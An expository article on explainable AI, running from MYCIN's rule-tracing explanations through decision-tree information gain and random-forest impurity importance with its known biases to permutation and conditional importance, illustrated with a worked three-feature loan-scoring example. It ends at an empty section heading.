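# How explainable AI methods moved from feature statistics for developers to explanations of single predictions for users

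## What an explanation of a model is, and who asks for one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to show people why a computer model gives the outputs it does. Some methods rank the inputs that a model relies on across thousands of cases. Others explain a single case, for instance by telling a loan applicant which entries in her file lowered her score. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) traces the term back about half a century, to rule-based advisory programs, and places current work in a second wave that came with machine learning. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) dates the take-off of that second wave to around 2015, based on publications and web searches.

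In this literature, a model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. The separate items in the description, such as an applicant's debt, a word in a text or a patch of an image, are called features. In machine learning, a training algorithm produces the function instead of a person writing it by hand. The algorithm starts from a general formula with adjustable numbers and changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of past cases.

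People can read some models directly. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a reader can see from the weights what each feature contributes. A small decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that anyone can follow. These models are readable by design, but Molnar and colleagues note that a regression with hundreds of features or a very deep tree is also hard to understand. A black-box model is one whose outputs people can observe but whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. A simple formula that a lender keeps secret is a black box to the person who has to make sense of it, and so is a neural network, even if a developer can see all of it.

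A black box has to be explained after training, by a second procedure that examines the finished model without changing it. This is called *post hoc* explanation. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. Other methods need access to the model's internals, such as a network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

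Most post-hoc methods approximate the model, so an explanation can differ from what the model computes. Fidelity is how closely the two match. Doubts about fidelity have contributed to a long dispute over whether to use opaque models at all. Liao and Varshney report that readable models can often perform about as well as opaque ones, especially on well-structured data with meaningful features. Practitioners still often choose opaque models because they perform better on the dataset at hand, take less human effort or come ready-made.

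The remaining distinction is scope. A global explanation summarises how a model behaves over a whole dataset, while a local explanation explains its output for a single input. An example small enough to check by hand shows how much the two can differ.

### A lender's model

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features: stable income, existing debt and a long credit history. Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise. The model computes

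score = 0.1 + 0.5 × income + 0.3 × income × history − 0.4 × income × debt

and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.5 or more. All eight combinations of features are equally common.

| Stable income | Existing debt | Long credit history | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | refusal |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | refusal |
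| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | approval |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | approval |
| **1** | **1** | **0** | **0.2** | **refusal** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | approval |

The applicant in bold has a stable income, existing debt and no long history. She scores 0.2, and the lender refuses her.

In this model, debt lowers the score by 0.4 for applicants with a stable income and has no effect for the rest, so on average it lowers the score by 0.2. A global explanation that reported 0.2 would be a correct summary but would not describe any individual applicant. That average may be enough for a developer who wants to compare debt with the other features, but the refused applicant needs to know that debt lowered their score by 0.4.

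### Three people with different questions

The developer, who built the lender's model, wants to know what it has learned across the whole range of applicants and whether any of that is a mistake. For example, if debt makes no difference to the score of someone without an income, the training data may have held too few such borrowers. The decision-maker and the affected person are both end users of the system, but they need explanations for different reasons. The decision-maker is the loan officer, who sees the score and has to decide whether to follow it in this case. The affected person is the applicant, who asks why the lender refused her and what would have to change.

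*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the people who need explanations by what they know. Developers know a lot about the technology and little about the domain, while the reverse is true of doctors and bankers, and patients and customers tend to know little about either. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for unifying explanation methods, has domain experts in particular ask whether a prediction agrees with what people in their field already know. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) also includes regulators and auditors, whose demand for formality can conflict with end users' wish for simplicity.

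These groups are a rough guide. In an example from Liao and Varshney, a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment program when she starts using it and the reasons for one patient's score when she treats that patient. To identify needs in more detail, Liao and her collaborators interviewed 20 designers and collected the questions that users put to 16 machine-learning applications, which gave them more than 50 questions in nine categories. Three of the categories (how well the system performs, what data went into its training, what one can do with its output) have little to do with the model's inner logic. The other six include "why", which a refused applicant asks to learn what produced 0.2, and "how to be that", which she asks to learn how to reach 0.5.

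An explanation of one person's case can be of no use to that person. Dhar and colleagues match global methods to developers and auditors, and local methods to decision-makers and affected people. But when they go through individual methods, they list gradient-based methods and surrogate methods such as LIME, which imitates a model near one input with a simple formula, as best suited to developers and auditors. The only local methods they assign to decision-makers and affected people are counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would reverse the outcome. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) offers a plausible reason for this mismatch, which is that researchers often devise explanations from their own point of view.

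### MYCIN and the physician at the keyboard

The decision-maker's question is older than the current wave of machine learning. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on which organism was probably causing an infection and which drug to give. Its knowledge consisted largely of if–then rules obtained from medical experts, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. Under one rule, a Gram-negative, round organism was strong evidence (0.8) for *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude something about identity and tested their conditions. If a condition was unknown, establishing it became a new goal with rules of its own. When the rules could not establish a condition, the program prompted the physician for the information.

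MYCIN recorded this work in a "history tree". Each node held a goal, the rules the program had tried, and the condition that made each failed rule fail. Users could move through the tree with two commands. WHY (why do you ask this?) went up one level to the goal behind the current question and printed the rule that linked the two. HOW (how did you conclude this?) went down to the rules or answers that had established a fact. The team had written all the rules using 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a more or less natural sentence.

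In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, rule 37 gives strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, the program moves up a level and explains that rule 3 uses the category to work out the organism's identity. The physician then types HOW to learn where the finding about oxygen came from, and the program cites rule 27. When the physician types HOW for the Gram stain, the program replies "You said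 so" and gives the number of the question that the physician had answered.

This facility started as a developer's tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's retrospective, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command for debugging. It displayed the current rule in LISP, the program's language. At the weekly meetings, the group saw that an English version would help justify the question to a physician, and the first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, already included it. Over the next two years, Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

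The team wanted to persuade physicians, who bore the moral and legal responsibility for treatment and so had to understand a recommendation well enough to answer for it. Scott and colleagues wrote that the aim was to make the program's decisions "acceptable, justifiable, and instructive".

Physicians agreed that a computer adviser should explain its advice. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe had 146 of them rate fifteen possible requirements for such a system on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice ranked first, at 1.42, and "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" ranked second to last, at −0.45. The sample leaned towards physicians with an interest in the subject, since 85 respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing and only 41% of the other physicians whom the researchers approached returned the form. The questionnaire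 measured what physicians wanted, not whether explanations improved their decisions.

Meanwhile, the same commands were again used for debugging. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a medical expert correct MYCIN's rules without going through a programmer. In the paper's demonstration, the expert rejects MYCIN's suggestion that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* might be responsible. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that produced the suggestion. This rule had applied partly because the organism's category was unknown, so TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that might have supplied the category and marks where each one failed. The expert judges both correct, concludes that a rule is missing, and types it in, so here a physician is also acting as a developer. (Davis had deleted the missing rule beforehand to stage the example.)

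### What the rules left out

William Clancey designed his program GUIDON to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, assuming that learners would understand rules that came from experts. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanation facility could help students when the rules did not include the reasons behind them.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the paper, uses the example of the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule and apply it, but it held no information that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which is why the rule exists. The order of MYCIN's questions could also puzzle a student, who might want to know why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, or the reverse. Often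 the reason was that MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when somebody had typed them in.

Experts can manage without these reasons. Physicians whom Clancey asked to justify rules they believed in and followed often could not do so, or did so slowly and tentatively. But a student needs some reason to remember a rule, and an expert who knows the reason can tell when a difficult case calls for breaking it. A decision-maker faced with a doubtful recommendation most needs to make that judgment. Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the symptoms. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adapted its explanations to the user.

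In today's terms, MYCIN's trace had excellent fidelity because it printed the exact steps the program had taken. Clancey objected that a faithful list of steps gives no reason to think the steps are sound.

A model made of learned numbers lacks even a usable list of steps. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a small neural network with two intermediate layers of 100 units each. The network would contain 10,601 adjustable numbers and could reproduce the eight scores in the table. A developer could print every multiplication and addition that leads to 0.2 for the refused applicant. The printout would record the calculation exactly, but it might not contain any line that corresponds to a statement such as "her debt cancels most of what her income earns her". MYCIN's intermediate results had names, like the category of an organism, because people had written the rules in medical vocabulary.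 Training only adjusts a network's weights to reduce error, so the intermediate results have no names. Clancey could fill in the reason for the tetracycline rule from medical knowledge, but nobody chose the 10,601 numbers one by one, so there is no author to consult about them.

Many explanation methods for learned models therefore use only the model's inputs and outputs. Some rely on perturbation, which means deliberately changing an input and recording how the output changes. Others fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one either everywhere or near a single input, and interpret the surrogate instead. Molnar and colleagues add a third approach, analysing the model's own components, but this ties the method to one type of model. Mechanistic interpretability, a newer field that tries to identify meaningful parts inside neural networks, takes this approach furthest. Dhar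 and colleagues describe the field as still largely oriented towards developers.

### The order in which the methods appeared

The history in Molnar and colleagues and the works that Dhar and colleagues cite give a rough chronology:

- **Mid-20th century onwards:** decision trees and rules learned from data. A tree-building algorithm can pick its tests by information gain, the fall in uncertainty about the label, in bits, that comes from splitting the data by a feature.
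- **2001:** feature importance, a score for how much a model relies on a feature across a dataset, as part of the random forest (a large collection of decision trees); also partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction moves with one feature.
- **The 2010s:** heatmaps that mark the parts of an image behind a neural network's classification.
- **2016 and 2017:** LIME, and then SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features as a game theorist would divide a payout among players. Both produce attributions, signed scores for how much each feature raised or lowered one prediction. Counterfactual explanations of learned models belong to roughly the same years.
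- **The 2020s:** explanations in ordinary language, including attempts such as *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* to get from technical explanations to prose with the help of language models.

The list, read from top to bottom, fairly reflects how the emphasis in machine learning moved from statistics for developers to explanations for users. But the idea of explaining a system to its users is older, since MYCIN printed its reasons for physicians some forty years before LIME. Liao and Varshney also observe that many of the newer algorithms were created mainly so that developers and researchers could inspect their own models.

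## Information gain and importance scores in decision trees

The Stanford group obtained MYCIN's rules by questioning experts. In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) wrote that such interviews usually yielded a few rules per person per day, while a complex system might need thousands. His program ID3 instead learned from past cases, building a decision tree by scoring each feature on how well it separated them. Developers later used such scores to describe finished models, and Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, count them among the earliest diagnostic tools in machine learning.

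### How ID3 chooses a feature

ID3 starts with all the training cases in one group. It picks a feature, divides the cases by their value for that feature, and repeats this inside each new group until every group contains only one label. Many trees can classify the same training cases correctly. Quinlan wanted a simple one, because a simple tree is more likely to reflect a real pattern and so to classify new cases correctly. Comparing all possible trees would take too long, so ID3 picks the feature that looks best at each step and never revisits that choice, which means it can miss a better tree.

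To decide which feature looks best, ID3 uses entropy, a measure from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about the label of a case drawn at random from a group. If p is the share of approvals in a group of loan applicants and q the share of refusals, then

entropy = −p × log₂ p − q × log₂ q

The result is 0 when all the cases have the same label. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, when the labels are evenly divided. The information gain of a feature is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

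gain = entropy before − Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × entropy of group

Suppose a developer trains a tree on the eight rows of the lender's table, with approval as the label. There are three approvals and five refusals, so the entropy is 0.954 bits. Splitting by income puts four refusals in one group, with an entropy of 0, and three approvals and one refusal in the other, with an entropy of 0.811. The average entropy after the split is 0.406, so the information gain is 0.549 bits.

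Splitting by debt gives a much smaller information gain. The four applicants without debt divide evenly between approval and refusal (an entropy of 1 bit), and the four with debt divide into one approval and three refusals (0.811 bits). The average entropy is 0.906 bits, so the gain is 0.049 bits. Credit history also has a gain of 0.049 bits, so ID3 would test income first.

The group without a stable income needs no further test. In the other group, the only refusal is the applicant with debt and no long history, and the two remaining features, debt and history, tie again with an information gain of 0.311 bits each. If ID3 tests debt next, a test of history then separates the last two applicants and completes the tree.

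Quinlan judged the method by how well its trees classified cases they had not been trained on. In one chess problem with 715 distinct positions, trees built from a random 20% of the positions classified over 84% of the rest correctly.

### From building a tree to describing a forest

Large trees were hard to read, even for people who knew the subject. Quinlan reported that experts often recognised little in the trees programs built for their field, and he considered this the main obstacle to using the method for large expert systems. Alen Shapiro avoided this problem by dividing a task into subtasks by hand, which replaced one opaque tree with nine small ones that each made sense to an expert.

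Random forests typically contain hundreds of trees, which made reading the trees directly impractical. The training program builds each tree from a different random sample of the cases and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. The forest then combines the trees' predictions by voting or averaging. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) point out that a feature's position in a single tree shows its influence, but a forest has no single tree where that position can be checked.

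The training program has already calculated how much each split helped, so adding up those numbers for each feature summarizes the whole forest with almost no extra computation. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* traces the single-tree version of this score to the 1984 work of Leo Breiman and his co-authors, who developed the CART method of building trees. A forest's score is the average over all its trees.

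Forest programs commonly use Gini impurity instead of entropy for classification:

Gini impurity = 1 − p² − q²

This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group, with the first put back before the second draw, have different labels. It is 0 for a group with one label and 0.5 for an evenly divided one. For each split, the program subtracts the weighted average impurity of the two new groups from the impurity of the group it divided. It then multiplies the result by the share of all training cases that reached the split. The sum of these reductions over all the splits on a feature, averaged over the trees, is the feature's mean decrease in impurity:

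importance of a feature = (1 ÷ number of trees) × Σ (share of cases reaching the split × fall in impurity), summed over every split on that feature in every tree

For the loan example, suppose a forest in which every tree tests income first, half of them test debt second and the other half test history second. (A real forest would be less regular because of the random samples.) The scores are:

| Feature | Trees that test debt second | Trees that test history second | Average | Share of total |
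|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 60% |
| Existing debt | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 20% |
| Long credit history | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 20% |

In a single tree, debt scores either half or twice as much as history, depending on how the program breaks a tie. Averaging over many trees evens this out. Each column of scores adds up to 0.469, the impurity of the eight cases before any split. In every tree that grows until its groups are pure, the scores add up to all the initial impurity, including any part that is only noise.

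### What developers used the scores for

Most people who read these rankings had trained the model themselves. In genetics, where a dataset may contain thousands of genes but only a few patients, researchers wanted to know which genes to study further. Strobl and colleagues list studies that used random forest importance scores to select genetic markers for complex diseases.

Developers also used the scores to make models smaller. The tutorial *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* describes a common test in which developers add a column of random numbers to the data, train the model, and discard every feature that scores lower than the random column.

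A ranking can also reveal a mistake. In the same tutorial, the number of bathrooms scored highest in a forest trained on New York apartment rents, which seemed suspicious. The developer then has to find out whether the error is in the data, the model or the score. In this case, the tutorial attributes it to the score.

### Why features with many values score too high

The problem was known before random forests existed. Quinlan describes a medical task in which the gain criterion selected the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, although specialists considered other features more relevant. Ivan Bratko's group, which was working on the task, suspected that gain favours features with many values. Mathematically, dividing one value of a feature into two can never lower its gain and almost always raises it, even if the division is meaningless.

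An application number is an extreme example of this. If the lender numbered its eight applicants from 1 to 8 and the program treated each number as a separate value, every group would contain one person and have an entropy of 0. The gain would be the full 0.954 bits, much higher than the gain for income, but the number would be useless for predicting a ninth applicant's outcome.

Quinlan's remedy was the gain ratio, which divides a feature's gain by the entropy of the feature's own values. The application number has eight equally common values, so its entropy is 3 bits and its gain ratio is 0.318. Income has two equally common values, which give it an entropy of 1 bit and a ratio of 0.549, so it ranks first again. Because the ratio can be misleadingly high when a feature hardly varies, Quinlan applied it only to features with at least average gain.

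Quinlan's experiments with the gain ratio gave mixed results. On one task where all features had two values, it produced a tree of 143 nodes, while the smallest tree known before had 175. When some features had many values, a different method gave smaller and more accurate trees. This method grouped each feature's values into two sets, so each test had only two branches. Quinlan believed that two-way tests would remove the bias toward features with many values.

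The trees in a standard random forest use only two-way tests, but Strobl and colleagues explain why they are still biased toward features with many categories. A feature with two categories can divide a group in only one way, while one with four categories can do so in seven ways and one with 20 categories in 524,287. The program tries the available divisions and keeps the best, so a feature with more divisions has more chances to produce a good result by luck, much as a researcher who runs many statistical tests will eventually find a significant one.

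To measure the effect, they simulated datasets of 120 cases with a two-valued label and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, no feature was related to the label, so a fair score would have rated them alike. Over 1,000 runs, the Gini-based score strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

In the second experiment, the two-category feature did predict the label, which was positive with a probability of 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other. The score still failed to pick it out, and the feature's average score was only slightly higher than when it had been irrelevant. The bias also affected predictions. The standard forest misclassified about 40% of new cases, compared with 34% for a forest that Strobl and colleagues built with an unbiased method of choosing splits.

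Zhou and Hooker found the same tendency with 1,000 cases and shallower trees. In their classification experiment, the two-category feature ranked first only when its correlation with the label exceeded about 0.2.

Real data can produce equally strange rankings. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID ranked third out of four, and still did after he shuffled the IDs at random, which removed any information they carried about the passengers. Deep in a tree, where only a few passengers remain in each group, some cut-off in the ID numbers will often separate survivors from victims by chance. Because the score is calculated on the same passengers used to choose the cut-off, the chance separation counts as a real improvement.

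Loecher sees the bias as a form of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. Averaging many trees removes much of the overfitting from a forest's predictions, but not from its importance score.

This bias also makes the random-column test less reliable. A column of random numbers usually has a different value in every row, and the score inflates features like that. A developer who discards every feature that scores below the random column may lose a useful yes-or-no feature.

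More data does not necessarily remove the bias towards continuous features. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, prove that if no feature is related to the outcome, the continuous features end up with all the importance as the dataset grows, provided that the trees have limited depth and do not split very small groups. They also analyse a numerical outcome that is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and random noise, all with the same variance. The two features matter equally, but the continuous feature's share of the importance approaches two thirds and the two-valued feature's share approaches one third.

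This happens because a fully grown tree keeps splitting until no impurity is left. Once the tree has split on the two-valued feature, that feature is constant in each group and cannot reduce impurity any further. The later splits must use the continuous feature, so it also gets the credit for fitting all the noise.

### Corrections, and what current software reports

Researchers have proposed at least four kinds of correction:

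- **Change how trees choose splits.** Strobl and colleagues recommend trees that select a feature with a statistical test that takes its number of categories into account. They also found that drawing the training sample for each tree with replacement, the usual practice, introduces a bias of its own, because duplicated cases create accidental associations. The forest treated irrelevant features alike only when they also sampled without replacement.
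- **Subtract the score of a dummy.** Marco Sandri and Paola Zuccolotto added scrambled copies of the features to estimate how much score a feature earns by chance. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a version almost as fast as the standard score.
- **Use cases the tree has not seen.** Each tree's random sample leaves out about a third of the cases. Loecher and Zhou and Hooker use these to check whether a split still reduces impurity. With Zhou and Hooker's version, an irrelevant feature scores zero on average.
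- **Add noise to the categories.** Li and Melikechi add a tiny random number to each category code before training. The zeros and ones of a yes-or-no feature stay clearly apart, but every row now has its own value, so the feature offers as many possible splits as a continuous one.

The last correction is the easiest to apply because it works with existing software. In Li and Melikechi's example with two equally important features, it changes the shares from two thirds and one third to one half each. Noise in the outcome still counts towards the scores, but both features get an equal part of it. An irrelevant feature can therefore still have a positive score, so the correction is better for ranking features than for deciding whether one matters at all.

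Li and Melikechi's tests on real data favour their method. They predicted 18-month survival for 306 patients with bladder cancer from 425 features, nearly all of them continuous measurements of small RNA molecules. Cancer stage, an established predictor of survival, had a median rank of 36 over 50 runs of a standard forest and 1 after they added noise. Zhou and Hooker's correction gave it a median rank of 2.5, while the kind of forest Strobl and colleagues recommend gave it 40.5. Nobody knows the correct ranking in such data, so the comparison relies on medical knowledge that stage should rank near the top.

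In a second test, Li and Melikechi avoided this difficulty by adding features they knew to be useless. They added a shuffled copy of each of the 20 features in German Credit, a public dataset with 1,000 cases. A selection procedure based on the standard forest scores chose an average of 6.7 of the 20 useless copies, including all three continuous ones every time. When they added noise to the categories, the procedure chose none of the copies.

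Despite these corrections, the biased score is still a default in widely used software. In 2020, Loecher described it as the default in most random-forest programs. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library for Python, defines a forest's built-in importances as the accumulated decrease in impurity. The library's developers warn in *Feature importances with a forest of trees* that these values can mislead when a feature has many unique values. As an alternative, they recommend permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after a feature's values are shuffled.

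### Why debt and history get the same score

Even an unbiased importance score would leave out information that an applicant needs, such as whether a feature raises or lowers their score. In the loan example, debt and history each receive 20% of the importance, although debt can only lower an applicant's score and a long history can only raise it. Importance has no sign because it is calculated from impurity, which stays the same if the labels are swapped. Three approvals and one refusal have a Gini impurity of 0.375, and so do one approval and three refusals.

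Like any global explanation, the ranking also does not describe a particular applicant. Income ranks highest, but the refused applicant has a stable income. Her path through the tree is more informative because it leads from income to debt and history and ends in a refusal. Some later methods explain a prediction by dividing it up along such a path.

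## Permutation importance and effect plots

Impurity-based scores exist only for tree-based models. Permutation importance, which scikit-learn's developers recommend as an alternative, works with any model but needs labeled cases.

### Shuffling one column

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of labelled cases, preferably from outside the training data, and measure its error.
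2. Shuffle one column of the data, for example by dealing out the applicants' debt entries again at random. Leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the same model on the altered data and measure its error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

importance of a feature = error after shuffling its column − error before

Half of the lender's applicants still have debt after the shuffle, but which half no longer has anything to do with their outcomes.

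Suppose the labels in the loan example are the model's own decisions, so the error before shuffling is 0. When a developer shuffles income, each applicant has an even chance of receiving the opposite value. Receiving it would reverse the decision for six of the eight applicants. The other two have debt and no long history, so the lender would refuse them with or without an income. The expected rise in error is therefore 6 × ½ ÷ 8 = 0.375. Changing debt reverses the decision only for the two applicants who have an income but no long history, and changing history reverses it only for the two who have both an income and debt. Debt and history therefore score 2 × ½ ÷ 8 = 0.125 each.

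These figures are averages over all possible shuffles. A single shuffle of debt can raise the error by 0, 0.125 or 0.25. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a package of importance measures for the programming language R, therefore recommends averaging over several shuffles.

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced permutation importance because a forest was "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". His version needed no separate test set because it used the out-of-bag cases, the ones that a tree's random sample had left out. After growing each tree, the program shuffled one feature among that tree's out-of-bag cases and recorded how the tree classified them. After all the trees were grown, it counted the votes for each case, compared the winning class with the true label, and reported the percentage rise in error.

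In one example, a random forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. Breiman then trained a forest on that vote alone, and its error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 votes.

A second example, on diabetes, was less simple. The second feature scored highest by far, followed by the eighth and the sixth. A forest that used only the second feature had an error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for all the features. Adding the sixth lowered the error to 26.4%, but adding the eighth instead lowered it only to 29.4%, even though the eighth had scored higher. Breiman explained that the eighth feature carries some of the same information as the second. If two features were identical, a forest would use both about equally and both would get the same high score, although a developer could delete either one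 without increasing the error.

### The same test for any model

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the procedure beyond forests. Their measure, model reliance, is a ratio:

model reliance = expected error with the feature switched ÷ expected error without switching

Switching means taking the feature's value from one random case and everything else, including the label, from another. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that its error doubles. Values below 1 are possible when a model has a relationship backwards. (The ratio does not work for the loan example above, where the original error is 0.)

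They preferred the word "reliance" because the score describes one model, and another model with nearly the same accuracy may use different features. They therefore calculated the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type whose error stays within a set margin of a reference model's.

They applied this range to COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Since they could not inspect COMPAS, they fitted their own models to predict its scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion holds only if at least one of their accurate models relied on those features as much as COMPAS did, which nobody outside the company could check.

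The people who read such scores are analysts, whether or not they built the model. Fisher and colleagues suggest using the scores to find the features that need precise measurement and the situations in which a model may fail.

### Applicants who could not exist

Shuffling causes no trouble in the loan example because all eight combinations of features are equally common, but features in real data usually depend on each other. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data has no similar cases, so the model must extrapolate, and its errors on these men reveal little about how it treats real patients. LIME has a similar problem because it also alters inputs.

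A small change to the loan example shows how much this can distort a score. Suppose nobody without a stable income can borrow, so two of the eight combinations never occur, and the other six are equally common. A second model makes the same decisions as the lender's model for all six, and so for every applicant the lender will see, but it would approve anyone with debt and no income. Shuffling debt raises the error by 0.167 for the lender's model and by 0.278 for the second. The scores differ because, on average, shuffling gives a debt to a third of the applicants without an income, who could not have one.

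Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. With independent features, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions all ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The linear regressions kept the correct order, but the forests and networks ranked these two above the three other features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

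To find the cause, they trained forests on 200 cases with two correlated features, of which only the first affected the outcome. On a graph of the two features, the real cases lay close to the diagonal, while the shuffled ones filled the whole square. In the two corners with no real cases, each tree had to use the average of cases from one end of the diagonal or the other. The forest's output there therefore changed with the irrelevant feature, which made that feature appear important. Neural networks failed differently, with predictions in the corners that varied widely from one trained network to the next.

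The error can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predicted house values in the Boston Housing dataset with a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features. Shuffling ZN, a zoning feature, increased the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average value for every house would give a squared error of about 84, so shuffling this one feature made the predictions far worse than ignoring all 13 would. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72.

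The restriction made much less difference for a random forest on the same data. This is probably because a forest's predictions are averages of training labels and stay within the range of those labels, while products of features can grow very large in regions without data. The plain regressions in Hooker and Mentch's test extrapolated correctly because they had no such products and the true relationship was linear. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the correlations alone how bad the problem is.

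### Shuffling only among similar cases

One remedy is to exchange values only between cases that are otherwise alike. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed this in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. Their method selects the other features that are statistically associated with the one under study, uses each tree's cut-offs for those features to divide the cases into cells, and shuffles the studied feature's values within each cell. In the six-combination loan example, this means shuffling debt separately among applicants with and without an income. Nobody without an income has debt, so nothing changes for them, and both models get the same score of 0.167.

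Restricting the shuffle also changes what the score measures. In an example from Strobl and colleagues, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, but the association disappears among patients whose illnesses are equally severe. Plain shuffling breaks the complication rate's links to both severity and mortality, so the rate can score high. Conditional shuffling measures what the complication rate adds once severity is known, which is little or nothing.

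Conditional scores can make an influential feature look minor. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores for Hooker and Mentch's simulation. Raising the correlation between the first two features from 0 to 0.9 lowers each feature's score from 0.167 to 0.033, even though both still have a weight of 1 in the formula. Hooker and Mentch saw the same decline when they dropped a feature and retrained the model, because each of the two features can partly replace the other. They recommend removing related features in pairs as well as one at a time.

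Which score is better depends on the decision. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, imagine a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease. If it can use only one, it should choose the test with the stronger link to the disease, whatever else that test overlaps with. If doctors already use an established test, the company should choose the one that adds more to it. Similarly, in genetics, a gene that merely sits near a causal one can help predict who will fall ill, but a biologist looking for causes would want it to score low. Debeer and Strobl treat the two kinds of importance as ends of a scale, and a threshold in their software sets where the score falls on it.

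Neither plain nor conditional shuffling necessarily recovers the formula behind the data. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations in which plain shuffling inflated the scores of influential features that were correlated. Conditional shuffling inflated the scores of influential features that were uncorrelated, at least when the trees had several features to choose from at each split.

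Conditional shuffling also requires a good description of how the features depend on each other. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that their restricted shuffle reproduces the original distribution, but only if the dependence follows a Gaussian copula, a particular mathematical form. A second method with a similar guarantee still gave the zoning feature a score of 54.

### How certain a score is

Repeating the shuffle shows how much a feature's importance score varies by chance. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026), a statistical comparison of published results, shuffled each feature 1,000 times and divided the error after each shuffle by the original error. Only one feature had a ratio above 1 in at least 97.5% of the shuffles. A ranking by average score would not have shown that the other features' scores were hard to distinguish from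 noise.

The limited number of test cases also creates uncertainty, which more shuffles do not reduce. *AICO* (2025) provides confidence intervals for it. The method calculates a feature's effect on the model's performance for each test case, sorts these effects, and takes the interval's limits from the sorted list. It chooses randomly between neighbouring positions in the list so that, under the method's assumptions, a 95% interval contains the true median effect in exactly 95% of repeated samples. For conditional importance, *xplainfi* refers to a significance test that Watson and Wright published in 2021.

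An exact interval for one model can still mislead an analyst who wants to learn about the world, because the model may be wrong. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) analyses how a model's errors affect its importance scores. For plain shuffling, but not for conditional shuffling, the analysis requires the assumption that the shuffled combinations could really occur.

### From a score to a curve

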